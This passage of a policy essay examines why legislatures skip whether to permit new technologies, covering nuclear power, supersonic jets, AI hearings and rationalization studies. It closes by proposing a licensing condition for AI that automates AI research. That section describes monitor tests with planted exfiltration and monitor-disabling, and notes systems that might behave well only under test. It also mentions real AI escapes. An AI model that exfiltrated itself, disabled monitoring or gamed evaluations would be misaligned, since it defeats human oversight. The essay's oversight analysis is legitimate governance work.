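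When Congress does decide who pays for the worst case, it usually limits what the company owes. It capped the liability of reactor owners in 1957 and freed websites from most liability for users' posts in 1996, and in March 2026 the White House asked it to protect AI developers from penalties for other people's misuse of their systems. But trial lawyers, who were well organised and had their own income at stake, helped hold up the self-driving car bill in the Senate until committee staff rewrote its clauses on lawsuits.

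Members seldom compare a technology with another way of getting the same benefit. In 2017 they heard that human error caused 94 percent of crashes and that driverless cars were the remedy, but they heard much less about lower speed limits or better automatic brakes. The SST is an exception here too. Airlines were already buying the alternative, subsonic jets. Taxpayers were also covering about 90 percent of the prototypes' cost, and a budget vote leads people to ask what else the money could buy.

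### How people judge what they think is coming

An inevitability claim could work by making people stop minding what they expect to happen, without persuading anyone that the technology is good. Psychologists call this rationalization, meaning that people adjust their judgment of an outcome to make it easier to live with. They have tested it on members of the public.

In the week before the November 2000 presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco's airport, a Palo Alto shopping mall and Stanford University for *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Each form opened with one of five forecasts from a panel of experts, ranging from a clear victory for Al Gore, by 51 to 43 percent, through a tie to an equally clear victory for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each presidency would be on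 a nine-point scale.

Republicans rated Bush higher when his victory looked more likely, and they rated Gore higher when Gore looked likely to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell. Their ratings of Bush rose only slightly, a trend that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.07). People with no party loyalty showed no trend, which suggests that only those who cared about the result needed to reconcile themselves to it.

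People in that survey may just have been following the crowd, because an election forecast also indicates what other people think. For a second study, the same researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees expected a change in tuition fees within three years. They varied the stated chance of the change (20, 50 or 80 percent), its direction and its size. Students much preferred paying less, but they minded a large increase less when it seemed likelier and were less keen on a large cut when it seemed unlikely. Likelihood made no difference to how they rated small changes. The published test statistics imply that this pattern accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings that the other factors didn't explain.

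This result best supports the inevitability account, since merely hearing that something would probably happen softened the views of the people with the most at stake. But legislators can influence whether a bill passes, while a student has no say over tuition and a Democrat in California in 2000 could do very little about whether Bush won.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, studied how people respond when an outcome is still open. They told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

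Students who thought the law was certain liked lower speed limits more than the control group did (a standardised coefficient of 0.26). Students who thought it still depended on a vote liked them less than the control group did (−0.18, p = 0.06). The effects were larger among frequent drivers, at 0.41 and −0.40, and absent among people who seldom drove. Psychologists call the negative response reactance, meaning that people value a freedom more because somebody is trying to take it away.

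The second experiment used 258 American adults and a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States. The other half served as a comparison group and read the same information about a ban in India, which would not affect them. Participants who read that the American ban was certain considered phoning while driving less important to them. Those who read that officials might vote the ban down, even if the chance was small, considered it more important. The interaction between the ban's location and its certainty accounted for about 9 percent of the variation not explained by either factor alone.

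A legislature about to vote is by definition in the uncertain condition. If this result carries over, a legislator who believes that the outcome depends on a vote will resist a policy she dislikes, however likely it is to pass. To stop her resisting, an inevitability claim would have to convince her that her vote makes no difference. Richard Blumenthal made a similar point about an AI pause at a July 2023 hearing, when he said he didn't think it was going to happen.

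The two sets of experiments are hard to reconcile. An 80 percent chance of a big tuition increase made students more accepting, while a very likely phone ban made adults more defiant. Perhaps people resist limits on what they may do more than they resist costs. One of the results could also be a fluke, because the groups were small, with about 25 people each in the speed-limit experiment and 32 in the phone experiment. The arrival of a technology doesn't obviously restrict anyone's freedom, but a proposed ban would, so the same psychology might lead people to resist the ban.

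Laurin's later field studies, in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), tested whether opinions shift as soon as a policy takes effect. People in San Francisco surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more favourable to it than those surveyed on the Tuesday before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers there recalled having done less of their smoking in those places than they had reported before the ban. In the third study, which was preregistered, Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his 2017 inauguration than before it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate and of people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

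These studies suggest that approval rises after adoption whether or not anyone properly examined the policy beforehand. A legislature that skipped the question of whether to allow a technology should therefore be careful about citing the technology's later popularity as proof that the question was unnecessary. The size of the shift also varies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage moved opinion much less.

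Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of these three papers, and attempts to replicate related work have failed or given mixed results. Much of that work concerns system justification, the theory that people are motivated to see existing arrangements as fair. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two preregistered Japanese experiments from 2026 that found none of the effects Kay and others had reported in 2005. Another entry, FORRT's *When Your World Must Be Defended*, lists a failed replication with 497 participants. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Kim, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) repeated a third study with 567 people and found limited and mixed support for the original result. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers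 et al., 2024) discusses what can be concluded from a failed attempt by many laboratories to reproduce a classic effect of cognitive dissonance, one of the theories on which the 2002 paper rests. Failed replications of related work are weaker evidence than failed direct replications would be, but the rationalization findings still deserve less confidence than their p-values suggest.

### What gets a legislator's attention

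*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the only experiment in this area that used legislators. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email nearly all state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total. Each office received a story about AI, expert information about AI, or only background on the think tank. The researchers then counted who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

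Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the background email, according to the summary on The Living Library, and expert information did about as well. Some offices read about growing competition between the United States and China, and others about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that ethical harm engaged legislators of both parties as much as economic competitiveness did. If arguments about a race with China crowded out other concerns, one would expect the China story to have drawn more engagement.

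However, clicking takes little effort, and an office can read both stories, while a committee scheduling a morning hearing has to choose between them. Staff probably did much of the clicking as well, and the experiment did not test how legislators handle a bill.

Two experiments tested how messages about AI change public opinion. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, tested several messages about an arms race with China on Americans and found that most did little to change their preferences. The one that had an effect produced a 27 percent drop in agreement that the country should invest more in military AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation,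 or no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Without any statement, 64 percent already wanted intervention, so voters in late 2024 don't seem to have resigned themselves to AI and automation.

None of these experiments tests an inevitability claim on legislators who are about to vote, and no newer experiment appears to. Kay and colleagues varied how likely an outcome seemed, but their participants were voters and students. Schiff and Schiff studied legislators but varied the kind of information. Any conclusion that inevitability claims change votes in Congress is therefore an inference from combining these findings.

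### Other explanations

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) defends the causal claim, arguing that the arms-race narrative limits regulation at home and reduces international efforts to vague statements of principle. Its evidence includes Senator Ted Cruz's statement that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation". This shows how Cruz argues, but not that the race changed his mind, since he might oppose the same rules if China had no AI industry.

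A legislator may also adopt the claim of inevitability after deciding to do nothing. Leach observes that assuming inevitability makes legislating easier, and cites the writer Michael Rothschild, who thought it pointless to take sides on a force of nature. If the assumption saves work, members who are short of time have a motive to adopt it, and in that case narrower scrutiny leads to the claim. The other competing explanations are more familiar, and each leads to at least one prediction of its own.

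Sometimes a legislature skips the question of whether to allow a technology because the answer is obviously yes. If that explains these cases, we would expect members to defend the technology on its merits and to reject a bad one however certain its arrival. Aviation in 1926 fits this explanation, and so does the supersonic airliner, since Najeeb Halaby's claim of inevitability was about as strong as such claims get and Congress still refused the money. But merit can't explain why Congress dropped the question of a rule for the people beside the runway, because they deserved one and Congress could have provided it while giving the airlines the approval they deserved.

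Committees with a stake in a technology may keep awkward questions off the agenda. If so, moving the subject to another committee should change the questions even when everybody keeps making the same claim, whereas the inevitability account predicts little change. The record favours the committee explanation here. The SST's supporters said the same things to everyone, but William Proxmire's subcommittee, which had no responsibility for aviation, called the critics. Nuclear power faced more hostile questions after Congress broke up its policy monopoly. But the senators who held the AI hearings had no AI programme to protect, and they still passed over the pause.

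Perhaps members ask about whatever the witnesses bring up, in which case a hearing full of critics should cover a broad range of questions. Industry did dominate the nuclear hearings of 1953 and had five of the nine witnesses on AI in 2023, which fits this explanation, but two other facts don't. The person who raised the liability question in 1954 worked for General Electric, so Congress dropped a question that industry had supplied. And in July 2023, two of the three witnesses had signed the letter asking for a pause, but no senator asked them about it.

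The last of the usual explanations is that nobody knew enough at the time. If that were right, a question would surface soon after the evidence did, in every committee and country at about the same time. The explanation fits endless feeds, which nobody had built in 1996, and the nitrogen oxides in SST exhaust, whose danger Harold Johnston calculated only after the votes. It doesn't fit the nuclear renewal of 1965. The Atomic Energy Commission had new, higher estimates of the damage a reactor accident could do, and most members of Congress voted without seeing them.

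Battiston and colleagues suggest another possibility, that politicians gain little from raising the subject. Reading a balanced or optimistic statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign a petition on AI and automation, and no statement polarised them. Parties look for issues that divide voters in their favour, so they may have left this one alone. If so, legislators should return to a dropped question when voters become angry, regardless of what anyone says about inevitability. The surge of AI bills after the warnings of September 2026 seems to fit this explanation, though escapes by actual AI systems had also given members new evidence.

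The July 2023 hearing is the best evidence for the inevitability account, because so many rival explanations don't fit it. The committee had no stake, most of the witnesses favoured a pause, and Blumenthal argued that a pause wouldn't happen, not that it would be a bad idea. Someone could still object that evidence of the danger was thin in 2023, or that he was right about how slowly Congress works. Inevitability explains little about why Congress dropped the four questions it dropped outright. Bargaining explains the age limit of 13, and haste and missing data explain the liability question. The race argument probably mattered in 1954 mainly because it created the haste.

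### How to separate the explanations

Researchers can now study thousands of hearings together instead of reading famous ones one at a time. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains records of 32,697 congressional hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, with details of the committee and witnesses. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) divides 16,130 hearings from 2003 onwards into about 3.3 million passages of speech and labels which are questions and which are answers.

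Neither collection reaches back to the nuclear, early aviation or supersonic hearings, or to the drafting of Section 230. Both cover the self-driving car hearings of 2017. Only CoCoHD could include the AI hearings of 2023, and some may be missing because the government can take years to publish a transcript. Many recent House Energy and Commerce Committee hearings are also missing, because the committee relied on video during the pandemic.

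A study would begin by collecting every hearing on a technology that was new at the time, such as drones, facial recognition or gene editing. Two people who did not know the hypothesis would then sort a sample of the questions by whether they concern permission, conditions, pace or who decides. They would also mark each inevitability claim and who made it. Software could code the remaining hearings once its labels matched theirs closely enough.

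The main comparison would be between questions that the same member asked about the same technology in hearings where a witness or colleague made an inevitability claim and in hearings where nobody did. Using the same member holds her general views constant. The rivals need measures of their own:

- whether the committee funds or promotes the technology
- what share of the witnesses came from industry
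- when somebody first published evidence of the risk
- whether another country's parliament asked the question in the same years

The technology's merits are the hardest alternative explanation to measure, but comparing two legislatures that considered the same technology helps. A self-driving car is about as good an idea in Britain as in the United States, so its merits probably don't explain why members of one legislature kept asking a question that members of the other ignored.

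The order of events matters too. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* used time-series models to test whether the public's framing of AI came before that of federal policymakers. The public led policymakers' attention to AI in general, but influenced their attention to AI ethics only when discussing economics. The same method could show whether members began calling a technology inevitable after industry witnesses did, or had been doing so all along.

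Such a study would need a lot of hearings. Suppose that 20 percent of questions concern permission when nobody claims inevitability, and that the claim cuts this to 15 percent. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

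where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. It gives about 900 questions on each side. Questions in one hearing resemble each other, however, so a hundred of them carry much less information than a hundred from separate hearings. If the correlation within a hearing is 0.05 and each hearing supplies a hundred questions, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. That makes about 5,400 questions, or 54 hearings, on each side. Few technologies get more than a hundred hearings while they are still new, so the study would have to combine several.

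Errors in the data would raise the number further. When Rudra and colleagues checked their software's labels against hand-labelled passages, about 87 percent were right, but nearly all the mistakes involved questions, which this study would count. More encouragingly, software could guess a questioner's party from the question alone only 59 percent of the time, against 51 percent for always guessing the larger party, but in some committees it was right more than 70 percent of the time. Party therefore doesn't determine what members ask in most committees, and the committee makes a difference that a study could detect.

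Transcripts cannot show the questions that members decided not to ask because they expected ridicule. An experiment would be better for that, and Schiff and Schiff have already shown how to run one. A researcher could send every state legislative office the same short note about a new technology, with links to two guides, one on whether and how to restrict it and one on how to speed up its adoption. Half the notes, chosen at random, would also say that the technology will arrive whatever the state does. Offices that read the extra sentence should open the guide to restrictions less often if the inevitability account is right, and more often if legislators react as Laurin's drivers did when the vote was still open.

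## Legal devices that keep the question of whether open

Congress voted on the supersonic airliner every year because the aircraft needed annual public funding. Nobody had designed those votes as a safeguard, but legislators can deliberately create such occasions for review. The renewal dates in the Price-Anderson Act made Congress reconsider the size of the nuclear accident fund, though never whether the country should build reactors. California and Austria found ways to take up that harder question, and Congress set up an office to help its members consider it for any technology.

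### California's condition on new reactors

Since 1976 California has barred new nuclear plants until there is a way to dispose of their waste. The state's Energy Commission, which approves large power stations, may not certify a reactor until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanent disposal exists and that the federal government has approved it. The commission must report any such finding to the legislature, and either house may reject it within 100 legislative days.

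Legislators passed this condition as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have made the state judge for itself whether a disposal method was safe. Under the legislators' version, the state only had to determine whether an approved method existed. Voters rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one in June 1976, and the milder law took effect.

The law survived in court because of its milder wording. Two utilities sued in 1978, arguing that federal law preempted the condition. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices upheld it. Justice Byron White wrote that Congress had reserved nuclear safety to the federal government, so a state could not halt construction because it thought reactors were dangerous. But states had kept their old authority to decide what kinds of power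 stations they needed and could afford. California argued that nobody could estimate the cost of the waste without a disposal method, and that reactors might have to shut down when their storage pools filled up. White accepted this economic reason and declined to examine whether it was the state's real motive.

Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, thought a state should not need an economic reason to ban reactors. In his view, states made the "threshold" decision whether to permit them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated how they were built and run. He would have upheld a ban even if legislators had passed it for fear of a meltdown. Blackmun's rule is better for a legislature that wants an honest debate, because White's rule encourages members to present a safety worry as a financial one.

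A year before the ruling, the Senate had tried to end the condition by declaring it met. Without debate, senators adopted an amendment by James McClure of Idaho under which a new waste law would satisfy any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology, although no such technology was in use. The House left the amendment out to avoid preempting the states, according to the bill's manager.

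California's financial worry was half right. American reactors did not run out of storage, because utilities moved older fuel into dry casks. But the federal government was supposed to begin collecting used fuel by 1998 and never has, so taxpayers have paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages. The Energy Commission has never made the finding that would lift the halt, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026).

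The condition survived about half a dozen bills in twenty years, according to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). It also lasted because only the federal government could open a repository, so neither the utilities nor the state could satisfy the condition. The halt discouraged people from studying the question it was supposed to keep open. Lisa Calderon, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, complained that because of it, state agencies left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 models of a clean electricity system.

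In February 2026 Calderon introduced a bill to exempt reactor designs federally licensed since 2005. An Assembly committee rejected that version in April, to the relief of the environmental groups whose letter Davis Vanguard (2026) quoted. Calderon amended the bill to require a study instead, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, leaving the halt in force. The Energy Commission must report on new nuclear power by 1 January 2028 and recommend changes to the 1976 provisions, according to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026).

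Calderon's allies worry mostly about climate change. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that lawmakers are much less concerned about stored fuel than about reaching the state's goal of fully clean electricity by 2045. California also has to decide about Diablo Canyon, its last working plant, which may run until 2030 under state law. Newsom said in August that he would not extend its life further (Baustin, 2026, *Gavin Newsom says he won't extend operations for California's sole nuclear power*). Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close the plant, told Insurance Journal that no utility in the state wanted new reactors because they cost too much (*California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban*, 2026).

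### Austria votes on a finished reactor

Maine requires a statewide vote before anyone may build a new nuclear plant, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. Austria held its vote after the plant at Zwentendorf was complete. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government wanted to start the reactor, but the conservative People's Party withdrew its support in 1977. The Social Democrats' own youth organisation then proposed a referendum, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*.

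On 5 November 1978, voters rejected opening the plant by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, or 50.47 percent to 49.53 percent. If 14,735 of the opponents had voted the other way, the reactor would have started. In December, parliament passed a law banning the production of electricity from nuclear fission.

The referendum reopened a question that Austria's main institutions considered closed. Pelinka (1983) points out in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* that voters defeated the governing party, the trade unions and the employers together. Austria could still refuse the reactor after paying for it, which slightly weakens Langdon Winner's claim that early choices become hard to reverse. But refusing so late was expensive, because the plant cost about 14 billion schillings, or roughly €1 billion, including upkeep and the eventual winding up.

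It is also hard to tell from the result what voters thought of the reactor. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so conservatives who had no objection to nuclear power had a reason to vote no. Pelinka describes the campaign as a confrontation between government and opposition. Kreisky stayed in office after losing and won a larger majority the next year.

The vote did not settle the matter at once. Kreisky and his successor's government both looked into starting the plant, and only the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended those plans, according to the House of Austrian History. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law. Austria could not vote on its neighbours' reactors, and in the 1980s Czechoslovakia opened a plant at Dukovany, less than fifty kilometres from the border.

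### What it costs to refuse

Austria built a power station at Dürnrohr, near Zwentendorf, that burned coal until 2019. Coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident, so refusing a reactor also leads to deaths when coal replaces it. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 2.8 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power.

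A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. That prevents about 190 deaths a year if it replaces average European coal power, or about 22 if it replaces gas. The estimates for coal and gas could each be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, and a coal plant with modern filters does much less harm than the average.

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists at Columbia University and NASA, applied such rates to the whole world in 2013. They calculated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, and caused about 4,900. Benjamin Sovacool and other energy researchers objected that Kharecha and Hansen compared nuclear power only with fossil fuels and ignored renewable energy and efficiency. This is a good objection to building reactors now, when wind and solar power are cheap. It is weaker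 for the 1970s, when a country that decided against a reactor would usually have burned coal, oil or gas.

Others think the study undercounts the dead from Chernobyl. Some estimates of the eventual toll are as high as 60,000, but even that is about a thirtieth of the deaths that Kharecha and Hansen think nuclear power prevented. Whether nuclear power saved lives therefore depends mainly on what it replaced, and much less on the Chernobyl toll.

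Germany is a more direct test, because it closed reactors that were already running. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures after 2011 led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more. Defenders of the closures reply that German renewable power grew by more than nuclear power shrank. But if the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal.

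California's law probably led to fewer deaths for each reactor it prevented, because the state burned more gas and oil than coal. It may also have prevented few reactors. In 1980 a federal district court found that the utilities would revive their reactor plans if it struck down the law, but utilities in states without such a law were also cancelling reactors.

Allowing reactors also had drawbacks, including the cost of storing waste and the small chance of an accident much worse than any that has happened. Neither California's condition nor Austria's ballot paper required anyone to compare these drawbacks with the deaths from coal. Someone needed to make that comparison before legislators or voters decided, and Congress had created an office that could do it.

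### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members depended on the executive branch for advice about that branch's own projects. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained that committees relied on testimony from "the very scientists who have conceived the program". During the House debate on creating the office, Charles Mosher of Ohio said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts.

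The law required the Office of Technology Assessment to identify alternative ways of reaching a programme's goal and compare their effects, a task that committees tend to neglect. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work. The staff set out options but did not recommend one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other products. The office's budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, about one dollar in every 70,000 of federal spending that year.

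In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote a paper for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. The Pentagon's missile-defence office asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. Congress kept funding the research, but its members had received an assessment of the shield's prospects from someone who was not promoting it.

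Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment complained that its reports took too long for the legislative timetable, that some were biased, and that the office served only a narrow group of members. They also thought other agencies could do the work. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress, which wanted a smaller government, stopped the funding, though this saved little money. The office closed on 29 September with 143 full-time staff, according to its closing notice (1996).

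The complaint about delay was fair. The complaint about a narrow constituency also had some merit, because only the office's board, its director or a committee chair could request studies. A committee's senior minority member had to ask through the chair. A chair who wanted to protect a technology therefore had some control over whether anyone examined it, and Congress did not have to discuss finished studies. This arrangement fits Edward Parson's finding that assessments rarely inform decisions in advance.

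The Government Accountability Office has taken over part of OTA's work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year, and in 2019 created a science and technology office that planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140. OTA's total included many smaller papers, so the two totals are not strictly comparable. The House approved $6 million to revive OTA in 2019, but the final spending law included no money for it. Congress never repealed the 1972 statute, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

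### A condition for AI that does AI research

Suppose Congress wanted to ask whether companies may develop AI systems that automate AI research before they can show that they would detect and stop a loss of control. Copying California's method means writing a condition and naming somebody to decide when a company has met it. One difficulty appears immediately. Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, so the condition needs two steps. In plain words it might read:

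> A company may not begin training an AI system meant to do most of the work of building its successor until it has shown that it can detect its most capable existing system acting outside its instructions and stop every copy of it. Before using the new system for research, the company must show the same for that system, in isolation. Each approval lasts one year.

The regulator would need a way to measure "most of the work." It could keep a secret set of research tasks that each take an experienced researcher a week, and apply the rule to any system expected to complete half of them unaided. The threshold of half is arbitrary, like the $500 million in the Price-Anderson Act, but Congress could let the regulator revise it and publish the reasons.

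An outside team could test detection by altering copies of the system so that they try forbidden things, such as sending themselves to an outside computer or disabling the monitoring, without telling the company which copies it had altered. By the calculation in the RAND study of self-driving cars, the company would have to catch 299 independent attempts in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that its monitors miss fewer than one in a hundred. For one in a thousand, it would have to catch about 3,000. Software can run that many trials far faster than cars can drive 275 million miles.

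Even a perfect score would leave doubt, because the planted misbehaviour may not resemble what a system would do by itself, and a system that recognised a test might behave well only while the test lasted. The trials would therefore provide more evidence about the monitors than about the system. The company would also have to shut down every copy of the system in a timed drill, without the system's help.

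The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the tests, but it should not make the decision. The Commerce Department, which runs it, also promotes American industry, so letting the Center decide would repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate. A separate commission, with members from both parties serving fixed terms, would be a better judge. It would publish its findings, and companies would have to report every escape to investigators independent of the commission, as accident investigators are in aviation.

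Congress could not copy the part of California's law that lets one house reject a finding, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law. It could instead require that the commission's first approval take effect only after both chambers pass a resolution and the President signs it. Members would then have to vote on whether to allow AI that automates AI research, with the test results available to them.

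### How the condition could fail

The easiest evasion would be to stay just below the limit, either by dividing the research among several systems, none of which does most of the work, or by keeping a person in the process who approves whatever the system suggests. The commission would have to test the systems together and measure what the person changes. A company could also move the work to a foreign subsidiary, and since it would use the system internally, outsiders might not find out unless an employee told them. The condition needs a protected way for employees to report such work, which the FRONTIER Act lacked as introduced.

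Senators could also repeat McClure's manoeuvre and declare the condition met in a paragraph of a budget bill. The House passed its moratorium on state AI laws in much that way in 2025. Requiring a vote on a separate resolution would not prevent this, since Congress can always change its own law, but it would make the attempt easier to notice.

California's halt became permanent because the people who wanted it lifted had no power to do so. An AI developer would be in a better position, since it can improve its own monitoring and run the tests again. But perhaps no monitoring method will work for systems more capable than their overseers, in which case the condition would amount to a ban. An expiry date would prevent that, but companies could then escape the condition by stalling Congress until the law lapsed. For a harm that may be irreversible, it seems better to keep the condition in force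 and guarantee by law a vote on it every two years, with no amendments or filibuster. Congress has voted on trade agreements under similar limits.

A permanent halt could also have victims. If automated research would have produced a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a year's delay would mean 100,000 more deaths. As with nuclear power, the estimate depends on the alternative. Companies could still use existing AI for medical research under the condition, so the loss would be only what faster AI research adds. The pause that Sanders and Casar proposed covers much more and could lead to more such deaths.

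Foreign development is the hardest problem. Austria's neighbours built reactors, but Austrians who worried about Zwentendorf were still safer without it. If a Chinese developer lost control of an AI system, Americans might be no safer for having refused to build one. Refusing might also leave them facing a rival with better technology. Congress could let the President suspend the condition on evidence that a foreign developer was close to automating its own research. But officials who want to go ahead tend to find such evidence, as Najeeb Halaby did with supersonic airliners. The law could require the President to show that evidence to the commission and to the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees, and could end the suspension after six months unless Congress agreed to extend it. An agreement with China to run the same tests would be safer, but American legislators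 can only invite China to make one.

### A vote or an adviser instead

The United States has no national referendum, but Californians could vote on the same condition, and several leading AI developers are based in their state. Even a losing campaign might help, since legislators wrote the 1976 law in response to Proposition 15. The vote would have to come earlier than Austria's, because a company can deploy a finished AI system the same day, whereas Zwentendorf did no harm while it stood unused. Early voters would know less about the technology they were refusing, and many would vote on their opinion of the governor or the companies instead, as some Austrians did with Kreisky.

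A state ban would also be easier to escape than a ban on reactors in California, because researchers can work from Nevada. Congress might also override it, as the White House proposed in March 2026. California would then keep its zoning powers but be back in something like the position White described. It could refuse a data centre because of the electricity and water it would use, but not for the reason it cared about.

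A revived OTA could study questions outside the commission's tests, such as what society would gain from faster AI research and whether people could get the same benefits more slowly. It could not stop or approve a company. A study that took two years, as OTA's often did, would be out of date by the time it was published, so an AI office would do better to publish a short assessment every six months and correct it as needed.

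Congress should also let the senior minority member of any committee commission a study directly. The chair could still decline to hold a hearing but could no longer prevent the research. The law could also require the committee to hold a hearing on the findings before the next vote on the condition.
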